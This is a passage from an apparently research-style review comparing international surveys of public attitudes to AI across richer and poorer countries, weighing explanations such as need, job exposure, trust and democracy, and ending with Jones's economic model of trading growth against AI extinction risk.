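But leaving out people who are offline cannot explain most of the gap in Latin America, where 80% had used the internet in the previous month. Even if nobody offline expected AI to help, the 30% who did expect it would make up only 37.5% of internet users (30 ÷ 0.8), little more than half of 70%. Panel members are better off than internet users in general, and six countries are not the whole region, but neither point seems likely to explain the remaining 30 or so percentage points.

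Differences in the questions probably explain more of the gap between the two surveys. Ipsos asked mainly about products and services and about people's own lives over the next three to five years, while Gallup's World Risk Poll asked about the whole country over 20 years. Someone in Peru could like the map on their phone and still expect robots to take their neighbours' jobs. Answers within the Ipsos survey also varied by topic, with 77% of respondents expecting AI to improve education and learning but only 47% expecting it to improve employment. In Germany, fewer than half of Ipsos respondents expected AI products to change their daily lives profoundly, while 59% of World Risk Poll respondents expected AI to help their country.

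The ranking in the World Risk Poll also changed when the question was about a specific product. In Afghanistan, 44% of people thought they would feel safe riding in a self-driving car, almost as many as in Denmark, which ranked first with 45%. Kyrgyzstan (41%) and Nepal (38%) were also in the top ten. So even in 2021, people in poor countries were not consistently warier than people in rich ones.

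Finally, the people polled by Ipsos and Gallup differed greatly in how much they knew about AI. Ipsos defined it as computers and robots doing things that traditionally require human intelligence, and 64% of its respondents said they had a good understanding of it. The figure was 78% in South Africa and 41% in Japan, probably because of both who joins survey panels in South Africa and how modestly Japanese respondents rate their own knowledge. Gallup also asked people who had never heard of AI, many of whom may have had only the interviewer's one-line description to judge it by.

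## What surveys found from 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, pollsters could ask about AI that many people had tried. Most surveys since have found that people in poorer countries view AI more favourably than people in richer ones. But part of that gap comes from who joins online panels, and the gap reversed when one pollster asked people about their own jobs.

### Online surveys about AI products and trust

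Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries for its 2026 AI Monitor. It asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, as it had in 2021. Agreement was highest in China (85%), India (80%) and Indonesia (77%), and much lower in the United States (38%) and Canada (34%). China led Canada by 46 percentage points in 2021 and by 51 in 2026, so the gap between them was about as wide after chatbots spread as it was before.

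Chatbots seem to have increased nervousness about AI more than favourable views of it. In Ipsos' 2023 survey, its first round after ChatGPT's release, 52% of people worldwide said that AI products made them nervous, up from 39% in the previous round. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and anxiety also rose.

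Favourable views of AI are a poor guide to how nervous people are about it, as India's 2026 results show. In its sample, 80% saw more benefits than drawbacks, while 63% said that AI products made them nervous, one of the highest shares of any country surveyed. At least 43% must have given both answers (80 + 63 − 100).

Ipsos warns that its samples in all seven of the countries most favourable to AI in 2026 are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, so its figures for them are probably too high. The American and Canadian samples are closer to the whole population, so the bias makes the gap between countries look wider than it is.

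The size of the error depends on how many people the panels miss and what those people think. In the World Risk Poll of 2021, people without internet access were 16 points less likely than those with it to expect AI to help. If Ipsos' Indian sample represented half of the country's adults and the other half were 16 points less favourable, the national figure would fall from 80% to 72%, and India's lead over the United States would shrink from 42 points to 34.

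The half of Indian adults not represented by the sample may be less favourable than that, because panel members tend to be better off than other internet users. But even if none of them saw more benefits than drawbacks, India's figure would be 40%, still slightly above the American one. If the sample represented only a third of Indian adults, agreement among the rest would have to fall to 17% to close the gap. That is possible if many of them have no opinion, but it would require a much larger difference than the one the World Risk Poll found. The gap is probably real but smaller than Ipsos found.

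Other surveys of this type found a pattern similar to Ipsos's. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed people online in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). About three in five people in emerging economies said they were willing to trust AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced economies. The emerging group included two high-income countries, Saudi Arabia and Poland, but no low-income countries. In June 2026 the research company Public First polled 15 countries and also found that people in advanced economies were the most pessimistic, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

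### Gallup on feelings about AI

Gallup's World Poll is a better guide to whole populations because it does not rely on online panels. Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup is using the poll to ask about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026, in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products. The results Gallup published in September cover the first 37 countries.

Gault reported that negative feelings outnumbered positive ones in only three countries: the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry, and that such worry seemed to be uniquely Western. Results for Germany and France were not yet available.

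All the Western countries on that list are rich, so the Gallup results are consistent with the Ipsos ones. But the phrase "worried West" is easy to misread, because in every worried Western country among the 37 except the United States, more people reported positive feelings than negative ones. Gallup asked about each feeling separately, so a country can rank high on worry and still be hopeful on balance.

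Egypt and Palestine do not fit a simple ranking by income, since both are far poorer than the United States. Diego-Rosell suggested that people who already live with great stress may let it affect their answers about AI, but said that Gallup's data cannot separate this stress from feelings about AI itself. The explanation is plausible for Palestine, where there is a war, and would mean that some of the negative feeling Gallup measured there has little to do with AI.

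The positive balance leaves out people who had not heard of AI, who made up about a fifth of adults in the median country and probably a larger share in the poorest ones. Some people who felt positive about AI also said they didn't trust it to give accurate information, the only kind of trust Gallup measured.

### Pew on jobs, inequality and daily life

The Pew Research Center interviewed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). It conducted the interviews by telephone, face to face and online, with national samples in most places. Gallup directed some of this fieldwork, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), so the interviewers are unlikely to explain the contrast between the two polls' headlines.

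Pew asked people whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years. In the median country, 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% were not sure, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). "Fewer jobs" was the most common answer in 34 countries. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people were unsure than expected fewer jobs, and in Nigeria slightly more people expected job gains than losses.

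*Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary of the results by the Russian news agency АПН, gives more figures for individual countries.

| Country | Expect fewer jobs | Expect a wider gap between rich and poor |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76% | 54% |
| Australia | 76% | 52% |
| United States | 71% | 46% |
| Greece | 68% | 42% |
| Canada | 61% | 41% |

All five are high-income countries. Across the whole survey, people in richer countries were more likely to expect job losses and to expect AI to widen inequality. But in every country, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. The share who expected AI to narrow the gap was highest in Pakistan, at 24%, and was 10% or less in most countries.

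Some of the difference over jobs reflects how many people have a forecast at all. TechSpot reports that within many middle-income countries, wealthier and more educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. The same could be true between countries, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because people who did have a forecast also differed from country to country. In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more, an almost even split. In South Korea, 76% expected fewer jobs and at most 24% expected more, so pessimists outnumbered optimists by at least three to one.

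Given the pattern within middle-income countries, an online panel there would include too many people who like AI products and too many who expect job losses. It would therefore exaggerate the gap with rich countries on Ipsos' question about AI products and understate the gap on Pew's question about jobs. This bias weakens the Ipsos result but gives no reason to doubt that people in richer countries are gloomier about jobs.

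Adults under 35 were more likely than older people to expect job losses in both richer countries (Canada, France, Singapore and Sweden) and poorer ones (India, Indonesia and Malaysia). Pew had asked the question before only in the United States, where the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven percentage points in two years.

In 2025 Pew asked a more general question in 25 countries: whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* plotted the answers against national income and found that people in richer countries were consistently more pessimistic. But the most enthusiastic countries were India, Nigeria and two rich countries, South Korea and Israel.

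In 2026, a median of 37% of people across the countries Pew surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI, and 41% were equally concerned and excited. The small rise in concern since 2025 is not a reliable trend, because Pew added 12 countries. Concern was highest in Australia (53%), the United States (52%), Brazil (52%) and Canada (50%), according to АПН. Brazil is an upper-middle-income country, so high concern is not confined to rich countries.

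Reports differ on where excitement about AI was more common than concern. TechSpot lists only Israel, while АПН adds Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. Pew may have treated those four as ties because the margins were small. In Bangladesh, only 10% were more excited than concerned. If АПН is right, even fewer were more concerned than excited, so at least 80% felt both equally or gave no answer.

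South Koreans gave the oddest combination of answers. They were among the most likely to expect job losses and the most likely to expect more inequality, but among the least likely to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life. The same people answered all three questions, so differences in sampling cannot explain the contrast. Apparently, people can expect a technology to cause serious social harm and still be glad to have it.

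Pew also asked Americans how AI would affect the gap between rich and poor countries. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 51% expected AI to widen the gap, 7% expected it to narrow the gap, 16% expected little difference and 25% were not sure. These figures cover only Americans, and people in poorer countries such as Ghana or Bangladesh may have quite different expectations of what AI will do for them.

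Pew asked people in seven middle-income countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. China was ahead of both in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, and in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. In the 25 countries of the 2025 survey, people generally trusted the EU more than China or the United States. The two sets of countries differ too much to tell whether opinions changed, but the EU's lead in 2025 did not extend to all middle-income countries.

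### Fear for one's own job

In 2025, Gallup International, a polling association unconnected with Gallup, asked people in 61 countries whether they worried about losing their own job because of AI, and the results were the reverse of the usual pattern.

| Economies | Net worry about losing one's own job |
|---|---|
| Low-income | +7 |
| Middle-income | 0 |
| High-income | −20 |

In low-income economies, worried people outnumbered unworried people by only 7 points, while in high-income economies the unworried led by 20. The low-income figure probably comes from a small number of countries, but the 27-point difference is too large to dismiss.

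This result is consistent with Pew's. If ten colleagues in Sydney all expect one of their ten jobs to disappear, all ten would tell Pew that AI will mean fewer jobs. Each might also tell Gallup International that they are not worried, because each has a nine in ten chance of staying. A market trader in a poor country may have no forecast for the national economy and still worry about her own income. Worry also depends on the consequences of losing work, which are worse for someone with no savings or unemployment pay, even if the loss is less likely.

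Age could account for some of the difference. Rich countries have more retired people, who have no job to lose. Suppose a quarter of adults in a rich country are retired and say they are not worried, and everyone else splits evenly. The net score would be −25, even though workers there were no less worried than those in the middle-income group. If Gallup International counted only people with jobs, retirees can't explain the gap between rich and poor countries, and the gap is more striking.

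The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) surveyed people in 21 countries for its *Human Development Report 2025*. Half of the respondents thought AI could automate their job, but six in ten expected it to help their employment, for instance by creating new kinds of work. In countries with low or medium human development, a measure that combines income, health and schooling, 70% of respondents expected AI to make them more productive.

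UNDP's and Gallup International's results are compatible, because UNDP asked mainly about what AI would do for people's work, while Gallup International asked about losing jobs. A translator in Nairobi might expect AI to double her output and also fear that her clients will soon manage without her. Together, the results suggest that people in poorer countries expect AI to have large effects on their own working lives, both good and bad.

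### Surveys with no ladder of income

Two studies published in October 2026 show no steady rise or fall in favourable attitudes from poor countries to rich ones. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) uses 2024 data from 29 countries in the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes in many countries ask the same questions. About six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs that people now do, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half with a robot performing a medical operation.

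People in the Philippines, a middle-income country, were the most concerned on all three questions. People in Japan and South Korea, both rich countries, were consistently more comfortable than average with driverless cars and robot surgery. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to average on surgery. Some of the clearest differences between countries on the most specific uses of AI were the opposite of the pattern Ipsos found.

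The Philippine result can be reconciled with Pew's 2026 finding that the most common answer there was "not sure" when people were asked what AI would do to jobs. Pew asked for a forecast, while the earlier survey was about worry, and people can worry because they do not know what will happen.

Bautista and colleagues also calculated that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The rest is variation among people in the same country. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to an individual's view, but country averages can still differ a good deal. For example, if 62% of people worry about AI in one country and 38% in another of equal size, each country is 12 points from their joint average of 50%. For a yes-or-no answer, the variance between the countries is 0.12², or 0.0144, and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The difference between the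 countries therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation, although their averages are 24 points apart.

The other study used the World Values Survey, which asks people about subjects from religion to trust in government. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional data from 24 national samples, in which 40,960 people said whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They first sorted countries into three groups by people's values, without using any answers about AI. The share of people with a favourable view of AI averaged 65.7%, 57.3% and 61.0% in the three groups.

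The groups do not rank in order from poorest to richest. The highest and lowest groups are 8.4 points apart, compared with 51 points between China and Canada, the countries at either end of the Ipsos ranking. Some of this closeness is expected because group averages hide extremes. Flanders and Nungsari also grouped countries by values, so their results test the effect of income only indirectly. An income pattern could exist among the 24 samples and disappear when countries at different income levels share a group.

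Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI, and it was among the leading predictors in all 24 of the survey's samples. Yet the group of countries most favourable to AI was the religious and traditional one, where optimism about science was not especially high. Optimism about science therefore predicts differences in attitudes within a country better than differences between countries.

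Other values had less consistent effects. Flanders and Nungsari also sorted individuals into 11 types by their values and social position, and the share with favourable views of AI ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the types. Among secular moderates, one of these types, those who reasoned in a more secular way were more favourable to AI. There were signs of the opposite among active members of civic groups who trusted institutions. Most of the disagreement about AI was between people of the same type, so it is hard to predict someone's view of AI even from a detailed description of their values.

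### The surveys compared

Across these surveys, the direction of the difference between richer and poorer countries depends more on the subject of the question than on the pollster. People in richer countries are less favourable about AI products and AI's effect on the national job market, but less worried about their own jobs. The evidence is thinnest for low-income countries, which Ipsos and Pew did not cover. The World Risk Polls of 2019 and 2021 covered more of them, but were conducted before most people had used a chatbot.

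| Survey | Sample | Question | Direction of the income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2026 | 23,532 adults in 32 countries, online | Do AI products have more benefits than drawbacks? | Poorer countries more favourable, but panels exaggerate the gap |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 47 countries, online | Are you willing to trust AI systems? | Emerging economies more trusting |
| Gallup, 2026 | 37 countries, national samples | How does AI make you feel? | Most worry in rich Western countries, but Egypt and Palestine also negative |
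| Pew, 2026 | Over 50,000 people in 37 countries, mostly national samples | Will AI mean more or fewer jobs in your country? | Richer countries more pessimistic |
| Pew, 2026 | The same people | Are you more concerned or excited about AI in daily life? | Richer countries more concerned, with exceptions such as Brazil and South Korea |
| Gallup International, 2025 | 61 countries | Do you worry about losing your own job to AI? | Poorer countries more worried |
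| UNDP, 2025 | 21 countries | What will AI do for your work? | High hopes in less developed countries |
| International Social Survey Programme, 2024 | 29 countries | Do AI and robots worry you in jobs, cars and surgery? | No steady pattern; the Philippines most concerned |
| World Values Survey, analysed in 2026 | 40,960 people in 24 national samples | Is AI good or bad for humanity? | No steady pattern |

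## Explanations for the differences between countries, tested from 2023 to 2026

Researchers have offered at least six explanations for why people in poorer countries view AI products more favorably than people in richer ones. People in poorer countries may need AI more, hold jobs that it threatens less, know less about its harms, or trust their institutions more. They may also be used to undemocratic government, or hopeful because their economies have grown. Each explanation fits some of the evidence, and very few studies can distinguish between them.

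### Need for scarce services

An AI tutor or health adviser is most useful to someone who cannot reach a human one. If need explains why attitudes differ between countries, people in poorer countries should be most hopeful about AI providing the services they lack. Within a country, the worst-served people should also be more positive about AI than those who are better served.

In 2026 the charity Restless Development and researchers from Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries. The researchers described the results in Stuff, a South African technology magazine. More than seven in ten respondents expected AI to bring them better education in the near future, and half expected it to improve their job and economic prospects within five years.

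Good teaching is scarce in many of these countries, which may be why people there hope AI will improve education. But Ipsos' respondents in 2021, many of them in rich countries, also expected AI to do far more for education than for employment. The youth survey also seems to have reached unusually keen users. Two-thirds of its respondents used AI every day, while only about 20% of people in the UNDP's survey used it at all, according to Brookings' *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development*.

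Records of what people do with AI are less affected by wishful thinking. Anthropic (2026) found that use of its model Claude for coursework was highest in the countries with the lowest output per person, while personal use was highest in rich countries. Anthropic's explanation is that the first people to use Claude in a poor country tend to be students and technical workers, and casual users come later. A shortage of teachers could also produce this pattern, but Anthropic's explanation is simpler.

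Overall use of Claude rises with income. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher output per head had about 0.7% higher use per working-age person. At that rate, a country half as rich as another would use Claude about 38% less. The theory of need could still be right, because the people who need AI most may be the least able to get it. In every African country in the youth survey except Nigeria, more than half of respondents said the cost of data limited their access. Language is another barrier, and one Ugandan complained that AI can barely spell Luganda.

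Ipsos found that better-off people within countries are more favourable to AI than others, which so far is evidence against the theory that need makes people favourable. But better-off people also have better phones and connections, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of need from that of access. Need is a plausible reason for high hopes about AI in education. None of these figures covers medicine or farming, where the case for need as an explanation should be strongest.

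### Jobs that AI can do

Chatbots write, translate and summarise, so they compete mainly with office workers, who are more common in rich countries. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) estimated how much AI's abilities overlap with workers' tasks in 108 countries. Exposure was about 0.8 standard deviations lower in low-income countries than in high-income ones, using a unit based on the variation among American workers. Most of the difference arose because people in the same occupation do different tasks in richer and poorer countries. For example, a clerk who keeps records on paper is less exposed to competition from a chatbot than one who works at a screen all day.

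People in rich countries therefore have better reason to expect job losses, and in Pew's 2026 survey they did expect more. Economics Observatory describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries that similarly found lower hopes for AI's economic impact among workers in more developed countries. The study suggests that generative AI automates service tasks that are more common in rich countries, while poorer countries can use it to modernise industries and make up for missing skills. It also suggests that workers in rich countries know more about the dangers. Economics Observatory notes that these explanations are hard to test.

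If exposure matters, office workers should be more pessimistic about AI than other workers in the same country, but the evidence is mixed. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), based on a survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, found that more formal education sometimes went with more negative views of automation. But *Beyond Positive Response Rates* found that managers and white-collar workers in the EU were more favourable than others to employers using AI to gather information on job applicants. That question was about hiring, so the answers are only a rough guide to fears of being replaced.

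Denmark is harder to explain with this theory. It is rich and has many office jobs, but Danes were the least afraid that AI would replace them in *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four democracies. Perhaps generous unemployment support makes the prospect less frightening. Indians were optimistic about AI, yet 27% named automation by AI as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade. Since 77% of the Indian sample had a degree, the respondents there were mostly people whose work AI could plausibly do.

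Exposure to AI also does not necessarily harm workers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of job advertisements in 39 countries, which found that wages rose slightly after ChatGPT's release for jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks. Exposure is still the best explanation for pessimism about national job markets in rich countries, but it does little to explain Gallup International's finding that people in low-income economies worry more about their own jobs.

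### Awareness of harms

People in rich countries have heard more about AI, including more bad news. *Bridging perspectives on artificial intelligence* (Mohammadi and Maghsoudi, 2025) analysed social media posts and found that discussions in high-income countries emphasised ethics, regulation and automation. In low-income regions, people talked more about economic difficulties and access to the technology.

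If awareness makes people wary, heavy users and educated people should be warier than others in the same country, and some are. In the youth survey, daily users worried more than others about who owns their data and about the power of AI companies. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, found that American users of AI expected it to replace more jobs than non-users did, by about five percentage points. There was no such difference in Japan.

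General opinions of AI mostly show the opposite pattern. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed individuals' answers to Pew's 2019–20 question about whether AI is good for society. People with more education were clearly more favourable in ten of the 20 economies and clearly less favourable only in India. EU workers who knew that their workplace used AI were also more favourable than others to its use in hiring.

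The two sets of results are consistent if experience with AI adds worries without removing hopes. Anthropic had Claude interview about 81,000 of its users. Those who valued AI for emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it, according to the technology news site DIGIT, but they presumably kept using it. Awareness may therefore explain some of the nervousness in rich countries, but it does not explain why people there see fewer benefits.

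### Trust in institutions

Few people can check whether an AI system is safe, so many may rely on the government, scientists and companies to do it for them. If so, people who trust these groups should have a better opinion of AI.

Within most countries, people who trust institutions more tend to view AI more favourably. Rice and Wu measured trust in five institutions on a four-point scale, and it clearly predicted a favourable view of AI in 17 of the 20 economies. One extra point of trust raised the odds of calling AI good for society by about 75% on average, which would take someone from a 60% chance of giving that answer to about 72%.

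The three economies where trust made no clear difference were India, Taiwan and South Korea, all among the four most favourable to AI. In India and Taiwan, more than 80% of those who took a side called AI good, so there was little disagreement for trust to explain. Even so, trust cannot be the main source of enthusiasm where people with little trust are nearly as keen. Across the whole survey, differences between economies accounted for nearly 7% of the variation in opinion, and about 5% after Rice and Wu controlled for trust, education, religion and views of science.

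Most of this research comes from richer countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that 28% covered the United States and 6% covered India. None of the eight countries it listed as the most studied was in Africa. Almost nothing is known about whether trust works the same way in Malawi or Tanzania.

Respondents in the youth survey were hopeful about AI, but they overwhelmingly wanted governments to set the rules instead of technology companies.

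### Undemocratic government

The most detailed statistical work on the gap concerns political regimes. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), a working paper from Hungary, combined the Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. People in less democratic countries were more accepting of AI, trusted it more and considered it more trustworthy.

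Other differences between countries account for much of this link, but not all of it.

| What the calculation allows for | Change in acceptance of AI for each extra point of democracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −0.13 |
| Output per head, education, age and sex | −0.07 |
| Knowledge of AI, training and confidence in using it | −0.03 |
| All of these | −0.05 |

With all variables included, two countries five points apart on the index would differ by a little over 0.2 points in acceptance, and the link with trust in AI was no longer statistically reliable. The results were much the same with two other democracy indices, with democracy scores from 2017, and without China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The 2017 scores rule out the possibility that the recent spread of AI weakened democracy and so produced the link.

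Kiss and Rosa-García also tested how much of the difference between emerging and advanced economies democracy explains. Acceptance was 0.51 points higher in emerging economies, and controlling for democracy cut that gap by about a third, to 0.34. But controlling for whether a country is emerging also cut the apparent effect of democracy nearly in half, from 0.13 to 0.07. Democracy and emerging status overlap too much to tell from these data which matters more.

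The sample is also small for the number of influences tested. The fullest calculation includes 11 influences for 47 countries, or about four countries per influence, and omits economic growth. The survey's online panels probably exaggerate the link, because many poorer countries are also less democratic, and people in some authoritarian countries may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

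In *WEIRD?*, Howell (2025) reached a similar result using 2023 Ipsos data from 31 countries. The title stands for "Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic". Views of AI were less positive in Western countries and in countries with more education, higher incomes and stronger democratic institutions.

Researchers disagree about why democracy would matter. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to unexplained official decisions demand fewer explanations from machines, or that they defer to authority. Howell mentions a nearly opposite possibility, that people tired of corrupt or inconsistent officials would prefer an algorithm. Either deference or distrust of officials could lead people to welcome AI, and the national average would look the same.

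Howell instead favours the explanation that people in Western democracies rely on institutions to make dealings with strangers safe, so they want official assurance before they trust a new technology. People elsewhere rely more on friends, family and their own experience. Howell adds that the presence of AI rules may change how Western publics see the technology, whether or not the rules make it safer. But the EU did not adopt its AI Act until 2024, a year after the survey, and the United States was among the least favourable countries despite having no general AI law. Laws already in force can therefore hardly have caused the gap, though talk of regulation may have had some effect.

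### Growth and the wish for change

Ipsos (2026) contrasts countries where people want to protect the status quo with countries where they want to change it. People with comfortable lives have much to lose from upheaval, while those whose parents escaped poverty through new industries may expect the next technology to help too. DIGIT reports that Claude's users in emerging economies were overwhelmingly positive about AI, and Anthropic suggested that early adopters there see it as a way to get ahead.

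This theory can explain Singapore and South Korea, which are rich and keen on AI but were poor within living memory. Other countries fit it badly. Poland's economy has grown quickly since the 1990s, yet only 54% of Poles who took a side in Pew's 2019–20 survey said AI was good for society, one of the lowest shares. Japan's economy has grown slowly for three decades, but its share was 78%. The share was also above 70% in Italy and Sweden, which are rich and had no recent boom.

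Hope for change may matter more than the experience of growth. Nigerians had the most positive expectations in the June 2026 poll reported by GZERO Media, although average incomes in Nigeria have stagnated for about a decade. GZERO Media links optimism in such countries to expectations of economic gains from AI. Discontent alone does not explain this optimism, since many French and American voters also want large changes but are wary of AI. They may differ from Nigerians in expecting the gains to go to other people, but testing this would require a survey that asks about it directly.

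South Korea and Taiwan also earn a great deal from making computer chips. People there may view AI favourably because it benefits their national industries, regardless of what they remember about economic growth.

### Why a comparison of thirty countries cannot settle it

Income, democracy, growth and region tend to be correlated, so their effects are very hard to separate. As an invented example, suppose a pollster surveys 30 countries and gets these results.

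| Number of countries | Income | Government | Growth | Region | Favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Rich | Democratic | Slow | West | 40% |
| 14 | Poorer | Less democratic | Fast | Asia | 75% |
| 1, like Singapore | Rich | Less democratic | Fast | Asia | 75% |
| 1, like South Korea | Rich | Democratic | Fast | Asia | 75% |

Among the 28 typical countries, each of the four characteristics predicts opinion perfectly, so no statistical method could separate their effects. The country like Singapore is rich and keen on AI, which counts against income as the whole explanation. The country like South Korea also counts against the type of government. The pollster still cannot separate the effects of growth and region, and everything the pollster has learned depends on two unusual countries that may be keen for reasons of their own.

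Real countries are less neatly sorted, so a regression on real data will always produce an estimate, but that estimate can depend heavily on a few unusual countries. Adding countries such as Poland, which grew fast and is lukewarm about AI, would help more than adding several that resemble France.

A pattern across countries may also not hold among the people within them, and assuming it does is called the ecological fallacy. Howell found that people in more educated countries had less positive views of AI. But in the same 2023 survey, highly educated adults were more optimistic about AI than people without a college education, according to Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous*.

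Graduates can be keener on AI than other people within each country, even if the country with more graduates is less keen overall. In a hypothetical rich country, 80% of adults have a degree, and 45% of graduates and 30% of others favour AI, so the national figure is 42%. In a hypothetical poorer country, only 30% have a degree, but 80% of graduates and 65% of others favour AI, so the national figure is about 70%. It would be wrong to conclude from these national figures that education turns people against AI. The same mistake is possible with income and democracy, and Flanders and Nungsari likewise caution against inferring a public's openness to AI from its national average.

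Researchers can reduce this danger by testing the same mechanism on individuals and on countries. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in jobs such as doctor, judge and journalist. People feared AI more in a job when they thought it lacked the qualities the job requires. Differences in these beliefs also predicted which countries feared AI in which jobs, as the researchers had said in advance. Nobody has published a comparable test of need as an explanation.

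### How to isolate the effect of need

The simplest improvement would be to compare poorer and better-off people in the same country, since they share a government, a growth rate and a region. They would still differ in schooling, internet access and knowledge of AI. A better study would compare people with similar incomes and equally good phone connections, some living near a clinic and others a day's travel away. Researchers would describe an AI health adviser with a stated chance of a harmful mistake and ask both groups whether they would use it. Their answers would show how much risk they accept, which hardly any of the surveys on AI have measured.

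People who live far from a clinic may differ in other ways, so an experiment would provide even stronger evidence. A health ministry that is opening 100 rural clinics over several years could choose at random which villages get theirs first, as the charity in Kenya did with its springs. After a year, researchers would ask people in villages with and without a new clinic the same question about the AI adviser. If people in villages without one accepted a higher chance of harm, need would be the likely reason. If the answers were the same, scarcity of doctors would be a poor explanation for enthusiasm about AI in that country, even if it fits the averages of thirty other countries well.

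## Growth against the risk of catastrophe at different incomes, 2023 to 2026

A person who lives two days from a clinic may accept a riskier AI health adviser but still refuse to risk human extinction for faster growth. Since 2023 economists have modelled the trade-off between growth and extinction risk. In their models, poorer people should accept more risk than richer people, but only if the growth reaches them. Existing polls can hardly test this, because pollsters have asked about extinction and loss of control mainly in rich countries.

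### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published as the journal article *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagined an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner who wants the greatest expected well-being decides how many years to run it before switching it off. If people survive, they keep what they have gained. Jones made up the 1% figure and chose 10% growth, five times the American average, to give the AI the benefit of the doubt.

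Each further year of running the AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of losing everything. Running it is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten years' consumption (10% ÷ 1%). Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. That is below ten, so the planner should start. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more years' consumption. The planner should stop when it is worth ten.

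How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. Economists describe it with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being at any income. If γ is 2, doubling consumption adds half as much well-being for someone who is twice as rich, and well-being can't rise above a fixed limit however much a person consumes.

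| Curvature (γ) | Years the planner runs the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth five years' consumption. Americans are already past that point, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. With γ at 1, raising this made-up number by one percentage point changes the risk of extinction the planner should accept from one in three to zero. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much risk to accept, though it is useful for showing what the answer depends on.

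Jones points out that people in the poorest countries, and Americans on low incomes, should be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. Under the formula with γ at 1, a year of life in a country with a tenth of American consumption would be worth about 3.7 years' consumption. At a yearly extinction risk of 2%, an American planner would refuse the AI, while a planner for the poorer country would run it for 13 years and accept a total extinction risk of 23%. The two planners cannot both get the outcome they prefer, because extinction would affect both countries.

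### Longer lives

Jones also considered a case where the whole risk comes at once, when people start using the AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, first for growth alone, then for a jump to unlimited consumption, and last for growth with a life expectancy of 200 years instead of 100.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
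|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little extra risk, because well-being soon nears its upper limit. Longer life has no such limit in the model, and life is also what extinction takes away, so the planner will accept a substantial risk of extinction to lengthen it.

Longer lives could matter a lot for poorer countries, where people die younger. In Jones's simplest case, which ignores growth and counts future lives fully, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%. By the same arithmetic, raising life expectancy from 60 to 80 would justify a risk of up to 25% (1 − 60/80).

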